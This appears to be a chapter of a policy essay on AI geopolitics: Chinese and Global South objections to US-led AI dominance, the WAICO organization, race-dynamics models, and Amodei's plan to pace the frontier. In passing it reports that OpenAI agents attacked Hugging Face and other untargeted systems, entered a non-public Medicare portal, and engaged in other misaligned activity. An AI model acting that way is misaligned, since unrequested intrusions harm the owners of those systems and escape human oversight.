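China and many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, often called the Global South, object to a world in which the United States and a few allies decide who gets advanced AI and on what terms. China has the second-strongest AI industry and might one day dominate other countries itself, so its objection can be a way of bargaining with a rival. Senegal and Pakistan have no such prospect and would have to live with whatever rules the winner made, so they can be seeking protection when they raise the same objection.

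### The Chinese government's position

The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in October 2023, calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system." It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back. It also opposes unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain, an obvious reference to American limits on chip exports.

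Some of these principles conflict with Amodei's plans. Companies would have to obey the laws of each country they supply with AI, so an American company could not offer Chinese users a chatbot that ignored Chinese censorship. Nobody could use AI to intervene in another country's internal affairs or "social systems," which would rule out using it to weaken autocracies from within.

The initiative lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, but when Chinese diplomats call for democracy in international relations, they usually mean that every government should have an equal voice. That principle would protect Kenya's parliament from Washington, but it would also protect the Chinese Communist Party from Chinese citizens who want foreign help. Amodei wants governments to answer to their own citizens but would not give every government an equal voice, while China wants an equal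 voice for governments without that accountability.

In July 2025 China released a 13-point action plan for global AI governance, three days after the Trump administration published its plan for winning the AI race. According to *China's vision for global AI governance*, from the CISS research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, China's plan moved from broad principles to practical cooperation, including technical exchanges and help for countries with little AI expertise.

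A more recent and much darker essay appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, 青原 (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and might threaten human survival. 青原 argues that no country can manage such risks alone, but that "individual countries" stretch the idea of national security, repeatedly impose export controls, and bypass the United Nations in favor of small clubs. 青原 also cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of AI venture capital.

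The remedy seems small beside the danger. Since rival blocs won't soon agree on much, the essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. That might work over decades, but a government that expected an intelligence explosion soon would presumably want to address that first. The essay also claims that rich Western countries start from individual rights, while developing countries balance these with the public interest. This is a doubtful account of what developing countries believe, since the constitutions of India and Brazil let citizens defend their individual rights in court.

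### An organization in Shanghai

China's main alternative to a club of democracies is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Tanzania, Togo and Georgia signed two weeks later, according to the Chinese state television report *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (央视新闻, 2026).

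By November, the World AI Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6 (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026). In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 曹 and 孙 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua that China was the first member to approve it and that officials were still working to get the organization running.

Each member of WAICO has one vote on its council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство* (Сытник, 2026), a commentary in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. Togo therefore has the same formal say as China. But the commentary leaves open whether WAICO will give poorer countries real technological power or mainly extend China's influence. China hosts the organization and has far more AI to offer than any other member.

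WAICO also covers only civilian AI, so its members could outvote China on a training program but not on how the Chinese army uses AI. It offers no protection against anyone who holds a decisive strategic advantage.

### Chinese reactions to Amodei

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked for China's cooperation in slowing AI development but also wanted to keep restricting its access to advanced chips. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook." Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, raised a more useful objection. If the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power, she asked, "what exactly does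 that cooperation look like?"

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for four decades and still signed arms control treaties with it. But those treaties did not require the Soviet Union to stay behind technologically. Amodei's proposal would be easier for China to accept if he said which restrictions would end in return for verified restraint.

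The Chinese commentator 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, thinks the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic exposes a deep contradiction within the US government over who controls AI. 周 also contrasts Chinese companies that let anyone download their models with American companies that only sell access to theirs.

Scholars outside the government often share its preference for the UN. *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, a translation and summary in the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, reports that all three want a framework centered on the UN. It also notes deep skepticism about turning such ideas into results, because institutions are fragmented and countries have very different abilities and needs.

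The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, developed a more fundamental objection long before the current AI race. He argues that a political principle is universal only if it works at every level, and that Western countries fail this test by practicing democracy at home and power politics abroad. He would replace the present order with one based on the ancient Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven," in which no country is an outsider. The political scientist William Callahan suspects that this would be a new hierarchy with China at the top. Zhao's criticism of democracies can be right even if his remedy is bad, and it closely resembles the republican complaint that people under a kindly master are still not free.

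Some Chinese scientists support strict limits on AI. In Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several Chinese colleagues joined Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, in calling for a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. But Chinese scholars can't safely say that the Chinese Communist Party should face such limits at home, so their silence on this isn't evidence that they trust the party.

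### Left out of the rules

Governments in the Global South object first to being left out of decisions about AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent international AI initiatives and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. Indonesia wanted to be a founding member of WAICO because, according to its state news agency ANTARA, countries that help write the rules from the start are more likely to see their interests reflected in them.

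In a statement on AI governance at its Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025, the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for the UN to have the central role and insisted on each country's right to regulate AI within its borders. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned at the time that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool for millionaires to manipulate people, so he was objecting to companies as well as governments.

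Critics also worry about dependence. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centers specialized for AI, and that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of those that other organizations used. In *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO* (2026), the Pakistani columnist Imran Khalid therefore welcomes WAICO as a step toward countries having their own computing power. But Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out that China is using cheap, downloadable models to win support in the Global South for its own role in setting rules. A country that stops depending on American companies this way may come to depend on Chinese ones.

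Export rules show other countries' dependence on American technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the American chip controls of October 2022 as unilateral and extraterritorial, since they also bind companies in other countries. The Biden administration's short-lived chip rule also ranked India, Kenya and Brazil below favored allies, though all three hold competitive elections. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both its camp and China's. Analysts quoted in Yuniar's *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (2026) warn that Indonesia's membership of WAICO could limit its access to American models.

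### Is AI a new kind of colonialism?

Some scholars think these are symptoms of an older problem. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, argues that patterns of power from the colonial period persisted after the empires ended and now shape AI. All three had ties to DeepMind, Google's AI company, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry.

They describe three patterns. The first is oppression by algorithm, when automated decisions favor some groups over others, as predictive policing can do. The second is exploitation, as when AI companies rely on poorly paid workers far away or test systems on people with little legal protection. Their example of such testing is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before its methods became notorious in Britain and the United States. The third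 is dispossession, when rules and standards written in a few rich countries leave everyone else with less control over their own future.

Billy Perrigo reported a case of exploitation in *Time* in January 2023: workers in Kenya had earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train its systems to filter such material. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that companies collecting data treat human life as a free raw material, much as empires treated land.

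The comparison has limits. The Kenyan workers could quit, unlike the villagers in Leopold's Congo. People whose data is copied still have it, although they may lose privacy and any share of the profit. Bad working conditions call for better pay and labor law, which Kenya's parliament could in principle provide. The comparison is more convincing about who decides working conditions, because companies could move the work to another poor country if Kenya raised labor standards.

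Mohamed, Png and Isaac recommend what they call reverse tutelage, in which people with more power learn from people with less. Mill assumed that the ruler would be the teacher. They think AI developers should expect to be corrected by the people affected, because a Kenyan nurse will know things about Kenyan medicine that developers in San Francisco don't. Such consultation would improve the technology, but it would not change who has the power unless the nurse could also refuse the technology.

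### Governments that disagree

Global South countries do not share a single position. Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan joined WAICO, but India did not. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, suggests that India stayed out because of security concerns and its other alignments, and warns that it could lose influence over the rules. India has long worked with democracies on AI. It was a founding member of a partnership with the United States and the EU in 2020 (The Quint's *India Joins US, EU in Global AI Group*), and in February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. Kenya was the only African country among the ten initial members of the Western-led international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*.

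India hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi that same February. Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for spreading AI's benefits to the Global South, and more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. But the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government would "totally reject global governance of AI."

A few days earlier, the UN General Assembly had voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Most of America's democratic allies voted with China, so the vote did not split democracies from autocracies. In July the panel warned in its report that rapid, uncontrolled deployment of AI carries great risks, and governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on governing AI. Many participants stressed human rights and closing the digital divide, according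 to the Xinhua account *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (张, 2026). The panel can only advise, and neither it nor the dialogue can stop a country from building any AI system.

### A democratic club and its outsiders

The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies weakens its own claim to authority if it shuts out most of the people who have to follow its rules about AI. The coalition claims authority to make rules because its governments answer to the people they govern. By the same principle, people who have to follow the rules should have some part in shaping them. The institute notes that the developing world appears only once in Amodei's June 2026 essay, as a possible recipient of benefits.

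It also argues, on practical grounds, that inspectors need access to wherever the dangerous work happens, which may be outside the coalition, and that countries are less likely to admit them under rules they had no part in writing. However, a much wider group of countries spent years negotiating inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, and those talks collapsed in 2001. The institute takes that failure as a reason to start designing inspections early.

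The argument about consistency applies when a coalition of democracies decides what Pakistan may buy, or makes medicines and computing power depend on joining. It doesn't apply if democracies require their own companies to test models before release. Pakistan would have little reason to complain about that, and Pakistanis might be safer. The institute wants a body broader than any coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them. That would be fairer, but it would need American consent, and the United States voted against a purely advisory panel.

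In defense of democratic leadership, Anthropic argues that democracies are most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if they are well ahead in AI. A small group of countries can also act faster than 193 governments, and Amodei would let others join later. But those countries would have to accept rules that others had already written, which Indonesia hoped to avoid.

### What people abroad say

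Governments may not speak for their people, so polls are a useful check. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries, and a separate sample of Americans, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government and 53% trusted the European Union, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. In India, 89% trusted their own government.

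China has a better general reputation than the United States in some polls. In April 2025, a survey of more than 111,000 people in 100 countries, commissioned by the Danish foundation Alliance of Democracies, measured the percentage of positive views minus the percentage of negative ones. The United States scored −5, down from +22 a year before, and China scored +14. Pew found more favorable views of the United States than of China across 25 countries. Ten of those countries are European, while the foundation's list includes many more poor countries, so the choice of countries may explain much of the difference between the two results.

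Southeast Asians have answered a question closer to Washington's draft letter. Each year the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics, business people and others which side their region should join if it had to choose. In 2025, 52% of about 2,000 respondents chose the United States and 48% chose China, but more than 70% of Indonesian respondents chose China. The respondents are unusually well informed and don't represent the public.

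None of these polls asked whether any country should dominate AI. Someone who trusts the United States more than China may still want neither to dominate, and the Pew figures suggest that many people feel this way. The polls also predate much of what both countries have done with AI, and opinions of the United States can evidently change a lot in a year.

### Objections that also apply to China

China's conduct undercuts its claim to oppose coercion. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, metals essential for chips and weapons. Like American chip rules, the measure applied to companies in other countries. China suspended it a month later in a truce with the United States. The Chinese Communist Party also doesn't give its own citizens the voice it demands for governments, and its repression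 in Xinjiang is a reason to doubt its talk of people-centered AI.

Hypocrisy doesn't make an objection false. If it is wrong for one country to decide which chips everyone else may buy, it is still wrong when China is the one objecting. But China's record matters when it asks for trust, for instance by promising to share its technology, because its promises have the same commitment problem as American ones.

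The complaints about exclusion, dependence and extraction apply just as much to Chinese dominance. In 2018 the Chinese company CloudWalk agreed to supply facial recognition to Zimbabwe, in a deal that would give it images of Zimbabweans' faces to improve its software. Ordinary Zimbabweans had no say. But Chinese companies currently publish many of their best models, so a bank in Nairobi that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, whereas Washington showed in June that it could cut foreigners off from American models overnight. The bank still needs chips, though, and a Chinese company could keep its next model to itself.

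"Digital sovereignty" is a more ambiguous demand. It can mean that Kenyans should control the technology they depend on, or that governments should control what their citizens read. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that internet shutdowns, blocked websites and surveillance are spreading in democracies such as India and Indonesia as well as in Iran and Russia. A sovereign right to regulate AI would protect both good privacy laws and censorship.

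Defenders of democratic dominance can also say that many of the excluded governments have no right to speak for their people. WAICO's members include Belarus, Cuba, Laos, Iran and Myanmar, where the army overthrew an elected government in 2021. Giving Myanmar's rulers a vote does nothing for its people, and might help the rulers get better tools for controlling them. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table," but the government that would take Myanmar's seat is at war with its own people.

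This is a good reason not to treat every government's vote as its people's consent, but it defends the actual coalition poorly because Washington doesn't choose its partners by how democratic they are. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which are monarchies without elected governments, both joined Pax Silica in January 2026. The Biden administration's chip rule put Brazil and South Africa, which have free elections, in the same group as the two monarchies. If the coalition's authority came from democracy, Brazilian and South African voters would have as strong a claim to a share in its decisions as Dutch or Japanese voters.

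## Does the democracy-versus-autocracy framing intensify the race?

The argument that democracies must win could make AI more dangerous for everyone, including people who have no vote in either of the competing countries. A government that expects a rival's victory to end freedom has a reason to take risks it would otherwise refuse, and its rival may then do the same. How much risk each side takes depends on how badly it wants to avoid losing.

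### Putting a number on enmity

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams that compete to build a powerful AI first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

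Suppose a country has a 50% chance of winning the race if it is careful and a 70% chance if it is hasty. Disaster follows 10% of its careful wins, 30% of its hasty wins and 10% of its rival's wins. The country values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe win by its rival at 1 − e, so e is higher the more it dislikes losing to that rival. The expected value of being careful is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − e) = 0.90 − 0.45e. The expected value of being hasty is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 × (1 − e) = 0.76 − 0.27e. Haste is the better choice only if e is greater than about 0.78.

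| Enmity (e) | Value of care | Value of haste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Haste raises the total chance of disaster from 10% to 24%, so a country would choose haste only if it strongly disliked the prospect of the rival winning. If the rival were careless too, and 30% of its wins led to disaster, the threshold would fall to about 0.71. Claims that Chinese developers neglect safety therefore also strengthen the case for haste.

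In the original model, each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster if it wins. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If two teams know neither their own skill nor each other's, both choose s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between them. When μ is 1, they are perfectly safe if e is at most 0.5, but at e = 1 they accept a 50% chance of disaster. The danger falls as μ rises, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

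Calling a rival's victory catastrophic implies that e is close to 1. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction would put it above 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they reason like the people in the Cold War who said "better dead than Red."

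The model doesn't show that high enmity is a mistake. If a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as extinction, haste is the better choice in this example. But e measures the difference between the two victories, and people who would live under foreign control either way may see less of a difference. A teacher in Nairobi who puts e at 0.2 would want both countries to be careful.

The framing can also increase hostility in China. A government that loses a contest between political systems may lose power, not just money as a company would in a contest for customers. Chinese leaders remember the fall of the Soviet Communist Party, so Amodei's "eternal 1991" would look like a disaster to them.

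### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that supports racing and revise its payoffs three times. The table shows one country's payoff in each situation, and its rival's payoffs are symmetric.

| After accounting for | Neither races | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
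| The dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first revision lowers the payoff when both sides race, because a race is dangerous even for the winner. If AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Laws and treaties also take time, and better AI can't speed them up much.

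Next, they lower the payoff for racing alone. A country might dominate a rival 15 generations behind but not one that is a single generation behind. The closer rival could also steal its models or sabotage its data centers. Finally, they raise the payoff when neither country races, because countries that cooperate can share safety research and agree on inspections and penalties.

In the last row, a country does best by holding back if its rival does too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and who will each chase a hare if they doubt the others. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back. The exact threshold matters little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum care only about the order of the payoffs, but a country's best choice depends heavily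 on what it expects its rival to do. Telling Americans that China is certain to race makes racing look sensible, and when they race, China has more reason to do the same.

The argument relies heavily on the final revision. In the third row, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. Only the gains from cooperation change that, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate how likely cooperation is. They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they suggest that extinction might be much worse than defeat, in which case holding back could be better even then.

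### War before the finish

Katzke and Futerman, who warned that a race could end American democracy, also think it could start a war. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, the losing side has a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes. Without that power, losing would be much less terrible and racing much less urgent. The belief that superintelligence would bring such power therefore makes the race both seem necessary and become dangerous. They too see a problem of trust, in which both countries would prefer restraint if each could be confident that the other would hold back.

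Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose the race, that the race could cause a war, and that humans could lose control of AI. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the newer paper develops the same case rather than providing independent support for it. Its most useful addition is an explanation of how a race could lead to war. Governments can count missiles but cannot measure the abilities of AI systems, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A race would also encourage them to let AI make nuclear decisions and would increase tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

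The paper is fairly cautious about predicting deliberate preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country would lightly attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and an intelligence explosion in a rival's data centers might frighten a government even more.

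### Who uses the argument, and does it work?

American policy has changed along with the language. According to The Cairo Review, officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general, then focused on China as an "authoritarian" country that might reach AGI first. In October 2022 the government imposed sweeping chip controls. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. President Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration cites the danger of falling behind as a reason not to regulate.

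Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. OpenAI objected to copyright rules on the grounds that they would leave the race "effectively over." Nvidia has argued that America leads by selling its chips to the world, including China, while Anthropic says it leads by keeping the best chips from China. Each company's recommendation would help its own business. Leading the Future, a political fund with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says it opposes policies that would let China gain superiority in AI.

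*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, describes technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the claims that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. They compare the companies to earlier interest groups that knew more than the public about a foreign threat and exaggerated it because they stood to gain.

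It is harder to show that the argument changes what governments do. Companies would oppose costly rules even if China had no AI industry, and American companies also race one another. Fortune (2026) reported in July that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious competitors would overtake it. The Trump administration has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to do so if it thought the survival of freedom depended on the race.

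Survey experiments offer more direct evidence about voters. In research published in 2013, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American respondents about bombing the nuclear sites of a country developing nuclear weapons. Support was more than ten percentage points higher when respondents were told the country was not a democracy. If people react the same way to AI, calling China an autocracy could make them more accepting of an attack on its data centers. A letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), mentions a finding that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against shared threats.

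But people can want to stay ahead and still support cooperation. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, people tended to agree both that the United States should invest more in military AI to stay ahead of China and that it should work hard with China to avoid an arms race. Most saw no conflict between the two. Governments have also competed and cooperated with a rival before. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles.

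China is an autocracy, so avoiding the word would be dishonest. The claim that anything is better than letting an autocracy win is what raises e, and it needs separate evidence.

### Is China racing?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh examined Chinese officials' public statements, China's investment in AI and how far it concentrates its resources. He found no good evidence that China was in a race to AGI, and concluded that the claim came almost entirely from American sources. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries in a real race would not let researchers move between them or let companies publish so many of their best models.

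Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Publishing a model can be a way of competing, since it wins users around the world. China has about a ninth of America's computing power, so it may seem relaxed because it can't go any faster, and outsiders wouldn't see a secret program. Some Chinese executives openly say they want to win. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Much of the research also predates the summer of 2026, when AI progress sped up sharply. Amodei attributes the speedup to AI having begun to help build its successors. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 shows that people close to the party leadership now take an intelligence explosion seriously, which could lead them either to slow down or to hurry.

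Chinese and American companies are both competing to build AGI, but there is no public sign that the Chinese state has organized an all-out effort to build it first. American policy could change that. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further American restrictions to push Chinese companies into building a self-sufficient AI industry. If the Chinese state did begin an all-out effort, it would be hard to tell whether warnings of a race with China had been right all along or had helped to start one.

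The Manhattan Project shows that a country can have a dangerous enemy without being in a close race with it. Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They were right that a Nazi victory would be catastrophic, but Germany had given up any serious attempt to build a bomb during the war. In late 1944, Allied investigators found documents showing how little progress Germany had made. The project continued anyway, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave it on moral grounds.

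### A lead as room for caution

Defenders of a democratic lead reply that the danger comes from a close race, because only a country well ahead can pause to check its models without being overtaken. Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would leave room for caution. On this view, a narrow American lead is the main threat to safety, and restricting Chinese access to chips reduces the risk for everyone.

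The enmity model supports part of this reply. Suppose a large lead gives the country a 90% chance of winning with care and 95% with haste, and the dangers are unchanged. Care is worth 0.90 − 0.09e and haste about 0.71 − 0.05e. Care is therefore better even if e is 1, because a country that is almost certain to win gains little by rushing.

The country that is behind has the opposite incentive. Suppose haste would double its chance of winning, from 10% to 20%. It would still usually lose, so its haste would add only four percentage points to the total risk of disaster. Haste is worthwhile for this country once e is greater than about 0.44. With that haste, the total risk would be 14%, still far below the 24% in the close race, so a large lead would make the world safer in this example.

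But the example starts with the lead already in place. The United States could gain that lead by slowing China down, as Anthropic mostly recommends, or by speeding up and taking the risks that the lead is supposed to prevent. China might also respond with sabotage or war instead of speeding up. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's version of the reply assumes both that China would let the United States reach superintelligence first and that an American government would use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about safety.

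### Slowing down without falling behind

In September 2026 Amodei proposed using the lead in this way, to give safety work time to keep up. The faster pace of progress helped convince him, as did an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

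His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

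China limits the second step. According to a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. Amodei thinks that if they slowed more, Chinese projects would pull ahead, which would be a "grave danger" to the world. But he also thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The American lead in public models is roughly four to nine months, so using all of it would still not give democracies a full year. To get the time Amodei wants, they would need a much longer lead or China's cooperation.

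Hawks think even this is too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump's instinct that winning comes first. Parrack answers them best, arguing that the American advantage in computing power would survive a slower pace of research. If China used half its computing power for AI research, each leading American company could match that with a small part of its own. The United States would still have about 17 times as much computing power as China left for running AI in its economy and armed forces. Accidents also cause delays, and failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules under discussion would affect the race by only 1% or 2%.

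Critics on the other side think the plan is too weak or too hostile to work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects that making superintelligence safe will require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

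Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but sees a contradiction in Amodei's plan. Amodei fears that advanced AI will escape human control, yet when he discusses China he assumes it will obey the Chinese government. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and so provoke a move against Taiwan. The letter in The Straits Times expresses doubt that China will negotiate with people who call it a grave danger.

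Amodei's own stake in the race is another problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace it wants to help set, and was preparing to sell shares. A rule that slows everyone equally tends to keep the leader in front. This is a good reason for governments to set the pace, but it doesn't make the plan wrong, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favorably to it.

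In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) gave more detail, proposing a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. He again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days and would delay automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Delays this short would barely reduce the American lead, but they are also far less than the extra year or two Amodei had in mind.

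The plan treats enmity (e in the model) as high and fixed, and tries to make room for caution anyway. This works while the lead lasts. Once the lead runs out, the same belief about a Chinese victory becomes a reason to speed up again, however unsafe the models still are.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's September essay. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to improve communication between their armed forces in a crisis. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes a summit with more pomp than substance, at which Xi said AI must develop under human control. According to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS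 News, 2026), the White House said the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence."

The announced agreements did not limit what either country may build and included no way to verify a slowdown, so they did little for the final step of Amodei's plan. They do show that talk of a race hasn't made cooperation impossible. Trump talks constantly about winning but was warm to Xi, and he usually presents the contest as between countries rather than political systems. That framing makes it easier to strike deals with an autocrat, though it also suggests that the race would continue without talk of democracy.

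Each side can still read the other's willingness to talk as weakness. Asia Times reports that before the summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Someone who believes this will see less reason to make concessions.

The incident channel could be useful even if neither side trusts the other. OpenAI's agents got into a non-public Australian Medicare portal in 2026, and Parrack reports that the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents. If American agents broke into a Chinese ministry in the same way, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack. American officials could quickly call to explain that it was an accident, though the Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe them.

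## Would American-led AI turn out better than Chinese-led AI?

How much danger a country should accept to win a race depends on how much worse losing would be. Most American writers assume that a Chinese victory would be terrible for everyone. *About the US vs. China argument* is a discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. In it, a participant from neither country admits to preferring American culture but asks for a "serious non-selfish analysis" of why Chinese AGI would be worse.

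Another discussion, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, separates the worry that China might be more likely to lose control of AI from the worry that it might keep control and create a worse future. Someone could believe either without the other, and the evidence for each is different.

### How each government treats its own people

The strongest evidence against the Chinese Communist Party comes from Xinjiang, where it has detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, phones, checkpoints and electricity meters and lists people to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that it flagged people for using too much electricity or avoiding their front door. According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform listed 24,412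 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and put another 706 in criminal detention. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may be crimes against humanity. China says the camps were vocational schools that prevented terrorism and that everyone had left them by the end of 2019.

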